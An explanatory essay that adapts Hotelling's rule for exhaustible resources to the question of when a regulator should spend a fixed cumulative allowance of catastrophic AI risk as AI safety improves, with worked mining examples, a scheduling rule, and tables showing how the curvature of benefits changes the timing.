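# Saving a catastrophic AI risk allowance for later because AI is becoming safer

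## The risk allowance and the comparison with a mine

A risk allowance for artificial intelligence is a fixed limit on the total chance of catastrophe that a society, or a regulator acting for it, will accept from AI over some long period. A catastrophe is irreversible harm on a very large scale, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Every use of powerful AI uses up some of the allowance. If researchers keep getting better at making AI safe, the same amount of AI will use up less of it in ten years than it does today. The society or regulator would then have to decide how much of the allowance to use now and how much to save for later.

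Economists have studied a similar problem for almost a century. The owner of a mine has a fixed stock of ore, can dig it up in any year, and may expect digging to get cheaper. The theory of exhaustible resources describes when the owner should wait. It also provides most of the tools for analyzing the allowance, although they don't fit it perfectly.

### Hazard, and how it adds up

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, borrows this treatment from the economics of environmental disasters. Hazard added up over time is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 - e^(-H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives an H of 0.12, or a roughly 11 percent chance of catastrophe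 within the year. The two numbers are nearly equal when H is small, but the gap widens as H grows. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the judgment Gan adopts for AI development at full speed, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

The allowance is counted in cumulative hazard because hazards can be added. Two years at 0.12 each make 0.24, which is a probability of 21.3 percent. Doubling the one-year probability would overstate this as 22.6 percent. A limit shared by many companies over many years is easier to keep in a unit that adds.

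The risk allowance, R, is a ceiling on H over the whole period. A society would set it by choosing the total probability p that it can accept and calculating R = -ln(1 - p). Accepting 10 percent gives an allowance of about 0.105, and accepting 1 percent gives about 0.01.

Hazard per unit of capability, h, is the rate at which AI uses up the allowance, measured as the cumulative hazard that one unit of AI capability adds. The unit must be stated each time because AI creates two kinds of hazard. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates state hazard, the risk of operating the current model for another month, from step hazard, the risk of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. The natural unit is a fixed amount of capability in use for a year for state hazard, and a fixed gain in capability for step hazard. Risk spending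 in a given period is h times the amount of capability.

Some invented numbers show why timing might matter. Suppose the allowance is 0.10 and h, the risk from one unit of capability in use for a year, is 0.02. The allowance then covers five unit-years. If better defences and better alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) bring h down to 0.01, the same allowance covers ten. Let g be the yearly proportional decline in h at a fixed level of capability. If g is 10 percent, h halves in about seven years. We assume for now that the decline is exogenous, meaning that it happens over time whatever the holder of the allowance does. This assumption is convenient but strong.

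### A way of reasoning, so far without a regulator

No government appears to have adopted a cumulative limit of this kind for AI. The numerical limits in older industries are rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites two. In aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Unused risk does not carry over under a rate, so a plant that has run for thirty years at a tenth of its limit still may not exceed that limit in the thirty-first.

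For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, the same review mostly describes capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer must take specific precautions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a more direct alternative, which is to limit the risk itself. For instance, a limit could specify by how many percentage points an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the thresholds proposed by companies and governments since the Seoul AI summit as largely qualitative or capability-based. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly set even an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, which is a much more modest measure than a total chance of catastrophe.

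Some laws do contain numbers, but for the size of a harm. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says that certain frontier AI laws define critical risk using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Such thresholds don't limit how probable such an event may become over twenty years.

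The phrase "risk budget" is already in use, but it usually means something other than a fixed total that gets used up. In *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring an organisation's AI systems, the budget caps the risk that datasets, hardware and models contribute at any instant, and it is never depleted. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a monthly rate, with less than 1 percent existential risk per month as its example. The closest precedent for a fixed total may be an early forum post, *risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, which proposed giving each human alive in 2016 an extinction-risk budget of 10^-15 and letting nobody build an intelligent system without one. For roughly 7.5 billion people, those budgets add up to between seven and eight chances in a million of human extinction.

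A risk allowance can be saved for later only if it is a stock, meaning a fixed total, rather than a rate. Under a monthly rate, unused risk lapses at the end of the month.

### Hotelling's rule

A resource is exhaustible if using some of it today leaves less for every later day. *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?* (Schmidt, 1988), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, relays a contrast between farmland, which can yield crops indefinitely if carefully tilled, and a body of ore, which can supply only a finite total of services. A risk allowance is exhaustible by construction because cumulative hazard can only increase.

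Harold Hotelling worked out what this implies in "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" (1931). He was answering the conservation movement's claim that unregulated private owners would exploit their deposits too fast (Livernois 2009, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*). He started from the observation that ore in the ground is an asset like any other.

Suppose a ton of ore sells for $50 and costs $40 to extract, and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who sells today makes $10, which grows to $10.50 in the bank after a year. An owner who waits gets next year's price minus next year's extraction cost. If that margin is going to be more than $10.50, every owner does better by waiting. Less ore then reaches the market this year and more the next, which raises today's price and lowers next year's until waiting is no longer more profitable. If the margin is going to be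 less than $10.50, owners dig sooner and prices move the other way. Owners will sell some ore in both years only if the margin grows by exactly 5 percent. *Hotelling's Theorem*, a short teaching note, applies the same argument to oil. Owners sell while the price is rising more slowly than the interest rate and wait while it is rising faster.

So price minus extraction cost rises at the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits get less weight. Economists call this difference the scarcity rent. The price itself rises more slowly. In the example, four fifths of the price is extraction cost, which does not grow, so the price rises by 1 percent, from $50 to $50.50.

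Nobody sells catastrophic risk on an exchange, so the allowance needs a version of the argument without a market. Imagine a planner who owns the stock S and wants the greatest discounted benefit from it. Let B(q) be the yearly benefit of using q tons, c the cost of extracting each ton, and ρ the discount rate. The planner chooses q for every date so as to maximise

∫ e^(-ρt) [B(q) - c q] dt, subject to ∫ q dt ≤ S.

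Consider moving one ton from one year to another. If the move would raise the total, the plan was not the best one. In the best plan, therefore, the last ton must bring the same discounted net benefit in every year in which any ore comes out of the ground. Call this common value λ. The benefit of the last ton, B'(q), is what users would pay for it, that is, the price p. Hence e^(-ρt) (p - c) = λ at every date, or

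p(t) = c + λ e^(ρt).

This is Hotelling's rule again. Here λ is the shadow price of the stock, the amount by which the planner's total would rise if the stock held one more ton. For AI, the shadow price of the allowance is the benefit gained from one more unit of allowed cumulative hazard.

*Why wait?* (2026) restates the rule as fixing only how fast the rent grows, while the size of the stock fixes its level. Schmidt describes how to find that level. One picks a starting price, lets it rise as the rule requires, reads from the demand curve how much people will use each year, and adds up the amounts. If the total exceeds the stock, one starts again from a higher price. At the right starting price, the last ton is mined just as the price becomes too high for anyone to want more. The smaller the stock, the higher the rent is from the first day.

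Hotelling also showed that private mine owners in a competitive market reach the planner's solution on their own if the interest rate equals the social discount rate and mining doesn't affect third parties. This result doesn't carry over to AI developers, because nearly all of the catastrophic hazard they create falls on third parties, so someone has to set the schedule for using the risk allowance.

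### When extraction gets cheaper

Mining technology improves. If the improvement comes with time alone, the only change in the rule is that c becomes c(t):

p(t) = c(t) + λ e^(ρt).

The price is the sum of a part that falls and a part that rises at the rate ρ. Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, used this to explain why metals had become cheaper for decades while miners were using them up. In her model, the yearly change in price equals the change in cost due to technology plus the discount rate times the rent. The price follows a U-shaped path. It falls early on, when the rent is small and technology is improving quickly, and rises later, when technology reduces costs by less and the rent has grown.

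In an invented example, extraction cost starts at 80 and falls by 5 percent a year, while the rent starts at 5 and rises at the discount rate, also 5 percent (all in continuous terms). The price, which is cost plus rent, starts at 85 and falls for about 28 years, so someone who watched only the first 25 years would see a steady decline. The price reaches its low of 40 when cost and rent are both about 20. After 50 years, cost is below 7, the rent is about 61, and the price is back up to about 67.

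Slade's model allows for the fact that mining companies tend to dig the good ore first. As the ore gets worse, extraction costs more, but the rent also grows more slowly. The two effects cancel in her equation, so the price change depends only on technology and rent. Her main example was copper. The average grade of copper ore mined in the United States fell from about 5 percent in 1900 to 0.7 percent when she wrote. The real price still fell until about 1940, because large earth-moving machines made it possible to strip-mine very poor deposits and froth flotation made it cheap to concentrate the metal. By then the industry had gained what it could from both technologies, and the declining grade began to push the price up.

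Falling costs also change the quantities, and this effect matters more for the allowance. *Falling extraction costs due to new technology*, a student exercise by Wilcoxen, gives a case small enough to solve by hand. An owner has 50 units to divide between two periods. In each period the price is P = 100 - Q, where Q is the quantity sold. The periods are a generation apart, so the interest rate of 100 percent amounts to 2.8 percent a year over 25 years. Extraction costs $40 a unit in the first period and $20 in the second, and everyone knows this from the start. The exercise doesn't include an answer, so the solution below and the comparison with a constant cost of $40 are worked out here from Hotelling's rule.

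With interest at 100 percent, the rent must double from one period to the next:

100 - Q2 - c2 = 2 (100 - Q1 - c1), with Q1 + Q2 = 50.

Substituting 50 - Q1 for Q2 and solving gives Q1 = 50 - (2 c1 - c2)/3. If cost is 40 in both periods, the owner extracts 36.7 units in the first period and leaves 13.3 for the second. If cost falls to 20 in the second period, the owner extracts 30 in the first and leaves 20. The table gives the prices and rents, along with a third case with a stock of 120 units.

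| Stock | Cost, first and second period | Extracted first | Extracted second | First price (rent) | Second price (rent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40, 40 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 63.3 (23.3) | 86.7 (46.7) |
| 50 | 40, 20 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 (30.0) | 80.0 (60.0) |
| 120 | 40, 20 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 46.7 (6.7) | 33.3 (13.3) |

Progress a generation away makes the resource more expensive today. The first-period price rises from 63.3 to 70, even though present-day mining is unchanged, because each unit in the ground is worth more and its owner charges more for it. Early use falls by 18 percent. With the larger stock, the rent is so small that the fall in mining cost outweighs the doubling of the rent, so the price falls between the periods, as on the left-hand side of Slade's U.

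By the formula, each $3 fall in the second period's extraction cost postpones only one unit. Even if extraction became free in the second period, the owner with 50 units would still extract 23.3 of them in the first, because the first units are worth a great deal to the people who need them now and the discount rate favors extracting sooner. An owner who overlooked the coming improvement and extracted 36.7 units in the first period would lose only about 1.6 percent of the total discounted benefit, including buyers' gains. The small loss may reassure anyone who has to defend a schedule for the allowance, although the figure is specific to this example and would be higher if the cost fell further.

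### How well the rule has predicted mineral prices

On the whole, Hotelling's rule fits historical mineral prices badly. Schmidt found that the real prices of copper, iron, lead, zinc and petroleum from 1870 to 1986 were volatile but had no significant trend. Many of these minerals cost about the same as they had a hundred years before. When he regressed price growth on interest rates, the coefficients had the wrong sign and did not differ significantly from zero. The data were too noisy for him to formally reject the rule, but he did not count that in its favour.

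Slade's U-shape seemed for a while to rescue the prediction that mineral prices rise. She fitted curves to the prices of eleven metals and fuels and to one aggregate index, mostly from 1870 to 1978. All twelve curves were U-shaped, and the curvature was statistically significant at the 90 percent level for all but lead. But her series ended in the 1970s, just after a run of sharp price increases. Livernois reviews the later work. With thirteen more years of data, Berck and Roberts found that most of the series did not return to a stable trend, so a U fitted to past prices gave no basis for expecting them to keep rising. Lee, List and Strazicich later allowed for sudden breaks and found stable trends between them, more of them falling than rising. None of their series rises unambiguously, though zinc comes closest. Two other studies partly support the older view. One still finds U-shapes after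 modelling inflation differently, and the other finds that copper's real price rises rather than falls once the price index is corrected for its known bias. From 2001 to 2007, the price of copper rose by 26 percent a year and that of crude oil by 16 percent, far faster than any plausible discount rate. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2017) find a downward trend in primary commodity prices from 1650 to 2010, with technology as a likely cause, though their aggregate is not confined to minerals.

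Prices test the rule only indirectly, because the rule concerns the rent, which hardly anyone can observe. Researchers estimate extraction cost and subtract it from the price, but the remainder reflects market power and temporary shortages of capacity as well as scarcity. Livernois reports one study with confidential monthly data from a single mine, which implied a negative interest rate, and another of fourteen Canadian copper mines that also went against the rule. In the Canadian nickel industry, the rent came to at most 5 percent of the metal's value. This is unsurprising, because known reserves equalled about seventy years of extraction and, as in the table's third row, scarcity matters little when the stock is large. The best result comes from old-growth timber in the American Pacific Northwest, where logging firms bid at auction for the right to fell trees several centuries old. The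 winning bid measures the rent almost directly, and its growth implied a believable interest rate of 8.6 percent, though even this test had little statistical power.

The rule did poorly partly because technology kept cutting costs and made poorer deposits worth mining, which increased the usable stock. Unexpected discoveries increased it too. In 1987 the US Geological Survey saw at most a 5 percent probability that as much as 222 billion barrels of oil were left to discover and develop. By Livernois's count, the world produced 478 billion barrels in the two decades after 1988 and still had proved reserves of more than 1,000 billion. Each unexpected discovery lowers the rent and starts the price on a new, lower path. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) derives price paths that rise more slowly than the rate of interest while exploration continues,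 and offers this as the reason tests based on past prices reject the rule while forward-looking tests generally do not. Cartels, monopolies and the prospect of a substitute technology that would cap the price also explain some of the rule's poor performance. According to climatechange.ie's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool*, economists who went through Hotelling's archives concluded that he did not design the rule to investigate energy markets.

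This evidence counts against the rule as a forecast of market prices, but much less against it as a guide for a planner. Given a stock, a cost path and a discount rate, a planner can calculate the best division over time, and no price series can refute that calculation. However, the record shows that people seldom knew the stock or the cost path. The holder of a risk allowance is better placed than an oil company to know the stock, because R is a decision and can't grow through discovery, though a later government could always vote itself a larger one. The holder is worse placed to know the cost path, because a mining company at least has its own accounts, whereas nobody can measure hazard per unit of capability directly. AI safety also has short records, and the rule can be hard to recognise even in much longer ones. Livernois simulated a price that obeyed the rule throughout, with technical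 progress, four surprise discoveries and some random noise added, and remarked that an econometrician with the first fifty or sixty of its hundred observations would hardly have recognised the rule.

### From ore to hazard

In the comparison with a mine, the risk allowance corresponds to the ore, and AI capability to the metal that users want. Risk spending corresponds to the ore dug in a given year. The ordinary costs of supplying AI, such as chips and electricity, correspond to the extraction cost.

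One difference from a mine favours waiting. Taking risk early endangers all the later years, whereas digging up ore early does not harm the people who want ore later. The size of the allowance limits this effect. If R corresponds to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole period, no schedule within it can lower the expected benefit of any later year by more than 10 percent, so the mine remains a fair first approximation when the allowance is small.

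The other, more fundamental difference is that safer AI reduces how much of the allowance each unit of capability uses. In Wilcoxen's exercise, each unit sold still took one unit out of the ground after extraction became cheaper. But when h, the hazard per unit of capability, falls by half, each unit of capability uses half as much of the allowance, as if a smelter could get the same metal from half the ore. That gives the holder a reason to save, since a unit of allowance kept for later will allow more capability. It also gives a reason not to, since people in the later period will need less of the allowance for whatever capability they want, and once they have plenty, more may be worth little to them. Cheaper extraction later clearly led the mine's owner to dig less at first, but these opposing effects leave open whether a falling h delays use of the allowance in the same way.

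## Spreading risk spending over time when hazard falls

When AI is becoming safer, the holder of a risk allowance always has a reason to move AI use to later years. The holder has a reason to save the allowance itself only if the value of extra capability falls slowly enough as people get more of it. If that value falls quickly, the holder should use up the allowance sooner than if AI were not becoming safer.

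Both results follow from Hotelling's argument with one change to the constraint. The rule and the numerical results below are calculated from that argument. The rates in the examples are illustrative judgments, not estimates.

### The scheduling rule

Let x(t) be the amount of AI capability in use in year t, and U(x) the yearly benefit from it after paying ordinary costs such as chips and electricity. Hazard per unit starts at h0 and falls at the rate g, so h(t) = h0 e^(-gt). The hazard is state hazard, and the allowance is small enough to ignore the chance that an early catastrophe cancels the later benefits. The holder chooses x for every date so as to maximise

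∫ e^(-ρt) U(x) dt, subject to ∫ h(t) x(t) dt ≤ R.

Falling hazard enters through the constraint, whereas falling extraction cost entered the mine owner's problem through the net benefit.

In year t, one small unit of allowance buys 1/h(t) units of capability, and each of these brings a benefit of U'(x). As with the mine, the best plan makes the discounted benefit of the last unit equal to the shadow price λ in every year of use. Hence e^(-ρt) U'(x) / h(t) = λ, or

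U'(x) = λ h0 e^((ρ-g)t).

A unit of the allowance is worth λ e^(ρt) in year t, as Hotelling's rule requires. If ρ is 3 percent and g is 20 percent, a regulator that charges developers for the hazard they create should raise the charge per unit of hazard by 3 percent a year. The charge per unit of capability would still fall by 17 percent a year, because each unit creates less hazard over time.

To get from prices to quantities, one needs to know how fast marginal benefit drops as use grows. Suppose that U'(x) is proportional to x^(-η), where η is the curvature. If people double their use of AI, the benefit of the last unit drops by 29 percent when η is 0.5, by half when η is 1, and by three quarters when η is 2. The left-hand side of the rule then grows at -η times the growth rate of x, and the right-hand side at ρ - g. Equating them gives

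growth of capability use = (g - ρ)/η.

Risk spending is h times x, so it grows at the same rate less g:

growth of risk spending = (g - ρ)/η - g = ((1 - η)g - ρ)/η.

Adding one percentage point to g adds 1/η points to the growth rate of capability use, an increase for any η. It also changes the growth rate of risk spending by 1/η - 1 points. Faster safety progress therefore postpones risk spending when η is below 1 (the change is positive), leaves its timing unchanged when η equals 1 (zero), and brings it forward when η is above 1 (negative).

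### What a saved unit is worth

The curvature η determines which of the two opposing effects of a falling h is stronger. If h halves by some future date and the holder spends as much of the allowance then as before, each unit of allowance yields twice as much capability, but the last unit of capability is worth only 2^(-η) times as much. The marginal value of the allowance at that date is therefore multiplied by 2 × 2^(-η), or 2^(1-η). At η = 0.5 it rises by 41 percent, which makes saving more attractive. At η = 1 the two effects cancel, and at η = 2 the marginal value falls by half.

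Cheaper mining only makes saving more attractive, because it does not make the metal more plentiful unless the owner chooses to dig more.

The calculation assumes that hazard is proportional to capability in use, which may understate the hazard of heavy use. If hazard is instead proportional to x^m, with m above 1, doubling use more than doubles the hazard. The same steps then give a growth rate for risk spending of ((1 - η)g - mρ)/(η + m - 1). The effect of g still changes sign at η = 1, but it is weaker, and the holder has more reason to spread use evenly.

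### Two periods

An adapted version of Wilcoxen's exercise shows both outcomes with a single demand curve. The marginal benefit of capability is 100 - x in each of two periods, interest between them is 100 percent, and there is no extraction cost. A unit of capability uses one unit of the allowance in the first period and either 1 or 0.5 in the second. Here R is the number of units of capability that the allowance would cover at today's hazard, so an R of 50 does not mean a cumulative hazard of 50.

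A unit of allowance must bring twice as much benefit in the second period as in the first:

(100 - x2)/h2 = 2 (100 - x1), with x1 + h2 x2 = R.

If h2 is 0.5, the halving of hazard exactly offsets the interest, and the holder uses the same amount of capability in both periods.

| R | Hazard per unit, first and second period | Capability used, first and second | Risk spending, first and second | Shadow price |
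|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1, 1 | 50, 0 | 50, 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 1, 0.5 | 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 120 | 1, 1 | 73.3, 46.7 | 73.3, 46.7 | 26.7 |
| 120 | 1, 0.5 | 80, 80 | 80, 40 | 20 |

With the smaller allowance, the prospect of safer AI cuts first-period risk spending from 50 to 33.3. With the larger one, it raises first-period spending from 73.3 to 80. The effect reverses at R = 100, where first-period spending is 66.7 either way. In the mine, cheaper extraction never causes such a reversal. With 120 units of ore, lowering the second-period cost from 40 to 20 reduces early mining from 60 units to 53.3.

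The size of the allowance matters because curvature changes along a straight demand curve. At x units of capability it equals x/(100 - x), so it is low when capability is scarce, reaches 1 at 50 units, and becomes very high near 100 units, where people want no more. A holder with a small allowance is on the part of the curve where each extra unit of capability is worth nearly as much as the one before. If the allowance is large, people will later have most of what they want, so the holder can be less careful now.

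Better prospects for safety can raise or lower the shadow price, which is the value of one extra unit of permitted risk. They raise it from 50 to 66.7 when the allowance R is 50, because each extra unit will allow more capability later, and lower it from 26.7 to 20 when R is 120. So safety progress can strengthen the case for a larger allowance when the allowance is tight.

Mistakes also lose more of the attainable benefit when the allowance is tight. With an R of 50, a holder who overlooks the coming fall in hazard spends everything in the first period and loses 10 percent of the benefit. A holder who expects a fall that never comes saves a third of the allowance and loses 5.6 percent. With an R of 120, the losses are 0.9 and 0.5 percent. In this example, overlooking progress is worse than wrongly expecting it, partly because the holder can still use a unit saved by mistake but cannot take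 back one already spent.

### A ten-year schedule

Suppose an allowance has to last ten years, the discount rate is 3 percent, and g is 20 percent, which would reduce hazard per unit by 86 percent over the decade. If risk spending grows at a constant rate a, the share spent in the first five years is 1/(1 + e^(5a)).

| η | Risk spending in first five years, no fall in hazard | Risk spending in first five years, g = 20% | Capability use in first five years, g = 20% | Yearly growth of capability use, g = 20% |
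|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 33% | 15% | 34% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 52% | 64% | 40% | 8.5% |

If hazard did not fall, the three schedules would be similar, and discounting alone would lead holders to spend slightly more than half of the allowance in the first five years. When hazard falls by 20 percent a year, the holder with a curvature of 0.5 spends a third of the allowance in the first five years, and the holder with a curvature of 2 spends nearly two thirds. Yet both use most of their AI in the last five years.

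For an allowance of 0.10, a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over the decade, the scheduled hazard rises from about 0.005 a year to about 0.019 if η = 0.5. If η = 2, it falls from about 0.017 to about 0.005. Two regulators who agree about the allowance, the discount rate and the pace of safety research could therefore set opening limits that differ by a factor of more than three, only because they disagree about how much people would gain from more AI.

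A convex hazard narrows this gap. If hazard rises with the square of use (m = 2), the share spent in the first five years at η = 0.5 falls only from 55 to 47 percent when g goes from zero to 20 percent.

### Resource-saving technical progress

Economists studied a closely related problem in the 1970s, after the Club of Rome had predicted that resource scarcity would end economic growth. Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether people could maintain their standard of living while using less and less of an exhaustible resource. Stiglitz's *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1974) is one of the main treatments. In these models, a technology is resource-saving if it gets more output from each unit of the resource. A fall in h similarly gets more output from each unit of the allowance.

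In a review of this literature, *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-renewable Resources*, Groth (2006) explains that Solow and Stiglitz modelled such progress as gradual. One of his examples is the coal needed to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which fell from nearly seven pounds in 1900 to less than one pound in the 1960s, or roughly 3 percent a year. Dasgupta and Heal instead imagined a single discovery, such as a lasting source of energy, that would make the old resource inessential at once.

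Progress in AI safety could lower hazard steadily or suddenly, and the scheduling rule can handle both if the holder knows the date of a sudden fall. Suppose a new method halves h overnight. At η = 0.5, the holder should quadruple capability use that day and double risk spending. At η = 2, the holder should raise capability use by 41 percent and cut risk spending by 29 percent.

Groth's model contains a counterpart of the rule for risk spending. With steady growth and no population growth, the fraction of the remaining stock used each year equals the discount rate ρ plus (η - 1) times the growth rate of consumption per head, where η measures how fast the value of extra consumption drops. If consumption is the capability in use, it grows at rate (g - ρ)/η, so Groth's formula gives (ρ - (1 - η)g)/η. This is the rate at which risk spending shrinks under the scheduling rule. Groth also notes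 that when η = 1, the depletion rate equals the discount rate however fast the economy grows. With η = 1, a 3 percent discount rate and no end date, a holder would spend 3 percent of the remaining allowance each year and would not need to know g.

Di Maria and Valente (2008), in *Hicks meets Hotelling*, state that consumption can be sustained in the long run only if resource-saving progress is at least as fast as the discount rate. Likewise, under the scheduling rule, capability use grows when g exceeds ρ and shrinks when g is below ρ, whatever the curvature.

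Di Maria and Valente caution that general technical progress can also be resource-saving. In the Cobb-Douglas production function that Stiglitz used, where each input has a fixed exponent, general progress at a rate ω is equivalent to resource-saving progress at ω divided by the resource's exponent. If the exponent is 0.05, general progress of 1 percent a year is equivalent to resource-saving progress of 20 percent a year. Better ways of using AI could similarly provide more benefit from the same risk allowance without making AI safer. If the benefit of a given amount of capability grows at a rate b, the effect on the schedule is the same as subtracting b from the discount rate. This growth therefore postpones risk spending at every curvature, unlike falling hazard.

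Groth and Schou (2002), in *Can non-renewable resources alleviate the knife-edge character of endogenous growth?*, come closest to treating an allowance for harm as a non-renewable resource. The stock in their model is an ordinary mineral, but they suggest it could also represent environmental quality, which pollution runs down. Past some critical threshold, any further decline would cause an ecological catastrophe. An AI risk allowance has no such natural threshold. Each unit of hazard carries its own chance of catastrophe, and society chooses the limit.

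These models have described history no better than Hotelling's rule has. According to Hart (2016), in *Non-renewable resources in the long run*, the basic version predicts that the use of a resource declines exponentially, but the use of metals and energy has grown roughly in line with world output. Hart traces the error to the assumption that extraction costs nothing. That assumption matters less here because every unit of the allowance is alike. But his data mean that the mineral industries offer the holder of an allowance no example of the steady decline in use that the rule often requires.

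Rising prices drive resource-saving progress in a market, but the allowance may have no price. In Di Maria and Valente's model, firms choose between innovations that save the resource and innovations that make capital more productive. In the long run they pursue only the resource-saving kind, because the resource's owners keep raising its price. Groth cites patent data in which higher energy prices were followed by more energy-saving inventions. AI developers would feel the same pressure to reduce h only if someone charged them for the allowance or rationed it.

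### Judging the curvature

No regulator can look up η for AI, but standard production theory shows what it depends on. Suppose that output comes from AI capability and a fixed amount of everything else. Let s be AI's share of the value of output, θ the rate at which extra income loses value to people, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace other inputs with AI when AI gets relatively cheaper. Then

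η = sθ + (1 - s)/σ.

While AI's share of output is small, the second term dominates and curvature depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution. With s at 10 percent and θ at 1.5, an elasticity of 2 gives a curvature of 0.6, because AI can take over many tasks from people and machines and more of it stays useful. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 1.95, because AI works only alongside people and machines, and more of it soon adds little unless they increase too. The Cobb-Douglas form that Stiglitz used has an elasticity of exactly 1, which gives a curvature of 1.05. A model built on it will therefore show almost no effect of safety progress on risk spending, and that result comes from the choice of function.

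Even for energy, which economists have measured for decades, the evidence on substitution is mixed. Groth reports that estimates of the substitution between capital and energy are inconclusive. In *Technological Change During the Energy Transition*, van der Meijden and Smulders (2014) consider an elasticity below 1 between energy and other inputs consistent with the empirical work. An elasticity for future AI systems would be a judgment about technologies that do not yet exist.

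Curvature can also change as AI spreads. In the example with an elasticity of 2, raising AI's share of output from 10 to 90 percent raises η from 0.6 to 1.4, because η then depends more on the value of extra income than on the ease of substitution. Groth notes that estimates of θ are generally above 1. So a society may have reason to save its allowance while AI is a small part of the economy, and less reason once it expects AI to produce most of what people consume.

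The term θ matters less for a country that can invest the proceeds of AI abroad. Dasgupta, in *Resource management in a trading economy*, shows that if a country can't affect the return on foreign assets, its best rate of depletion does not depend on the discount rate or on how fast extra consumption loses its value. The country should use the resource when it earns most and let its investments spread the income over time. For the allowance, the foreign rate of return then replaces ρ, and θ drops out. But the world as a whole cannot invest abroad, and some benefits of AI, such as a cure for a disease, are of no use to people who die before the cure arrives.

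### When it always pays to wait longer

The result for η = 0.5 depends heavily on the ten-year deadline. Risk spending in that case grows by 14 percent a year and is highest on the last day. With a twenty-year deadline, the share spent in the first five years would drop from 33 percent to 7 percent. Van der Meijden and Smulders find a similar pattern in some of their fossil fuel scenarios, where extraction can keep rising until the stock runs out because another energy source then takes over. Without either a deadline or a replacement, a problem that calls for steadily rising spending or extraction has no solution.

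Over an unlimited future, total risk spending can stay within R only if it shrinks over time. By the growth formula this requires

ρ > (1 - η)g.

When η is 1 or more, any positive discount rate satisfies the condition. When η is below 1, the condition limits how large g can be. With a discount rate of 3 percent and an η of 0.5, g must be below 6 percent. If g is 5 percent, the holder should spend 1 percent of the remaining allowance each year, compared with 6 percent if hazard were not falling.

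Above the limit, there is no best plan because the holder can always do better by waiting longer. Suppose a holder saves the whole allowance and spends it evenly over a single year, T years from now. The amount of capability this allows is R/h(T), which grows at the rate g as the holder delays. When η is below 1, the benefit of that year is proportional to x^(1-η), so it grows at (1 - η)g, while discounting reduces it at ρ. With g at 20 percent, ρ at 3 percent and η at 0.5, each further year of delay adds about 7 percent to the discounted benefit. A holder who keeps delaying for this reason never uses the allowance and gets nothing from it. There is also no best plan exactly at the limit, because the holder always gains by spreading the allowance over a longer period.

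At these rates the problem disappears only if η is above 0.85. A lower discount rate makes it worse. People who weigh future generations equally with themselves, and so set ρ to zero, would wait forever at any η below 1 as long as hazard kept falling, however slowly. Anything that might make the allowance worthless reduces the problem. Groth describes work by Dasgupta, Heal and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, the chance of a breakthrough that would make a resource unimportant acts like an addition to the discount rate. In the example, that chance would have to exceed 7 percent a year to restore a best plan.

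Endless waiting requires both that benefits keep growing without limit as capability increases and that hazard keeps falling at the same rate. These assumptions can't both hold forever, and if either fails, the wait is finite.

Suppose first that the marginal benefit is 100 - x every year, as in the two-period case, so that nobody wants more than 100 units. With g at 20 percent and ρ at 3 percent, the best plan may still begin with a complete halt, because the first unit of capability is never worth more than 100 and may be worth less than the allowance it uses up. The halt lasts about four years if R would cover one year of full use at today's hazard, and about sixteen years if R would cover only a tenth of a year. No halt is needed if R would cover 2.3 years or more. After any halt, use rises gradually toward 100 units.

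### When the fall levels off

The other solution is for safety progress to slow down, as it did in copper mining. The growth formula uses the value of g at each moment, so for a curvature below 1, risk spending rises as long as g is above ρ/(1 - η) and falls once g drops below it. At η = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, risk spending peaks when the yearly fall in hazard slows to 6 percent.

If hazard per unit follows h(t) = h0 (0.1 + 0.9 e^(-0.2t)), approaching a floor at a tenth of its present level, this happens after about fifteen years. Hazard per unit is then 14 percent of its present level, so most of the available improvement has already occurred, and the holder doesn't wait for the rest.

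In a simpler case, hazard falls by 20 percent a year for a limited time and then stays constant, with ρ at 3 percent and no end date. The table shows how the share of the allowance that the holder should spend in the first ten years depends on how long the decline lasts.

| How long hazard falls | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 45% | 26% | 14% |
| 5 years | 39% | 26% | 16% |
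| 10 years | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| 20 years | 6% | 26% | 41% |

A best plan now exists in every case, but at a curvature of 0.5 it depends heavily on how long the holder expects progress to last. A holder who expects five years of progress uses 39 percent of the allowance in the first decade, while one who expects twenty uses only 6 percent. The two plans already differ in the first year, before anyone can observe which forecast is right. Hart relays a similar caution from John Livernois and a co-author, who remarked in work on mineral prices that assumed outside trends in productivity could reconcile their results with "any kind of behaviour for scarcity rent and price over time". Someone who proposes a long wait should therefore have to defend the assumed duration of progress as well as its present rate.

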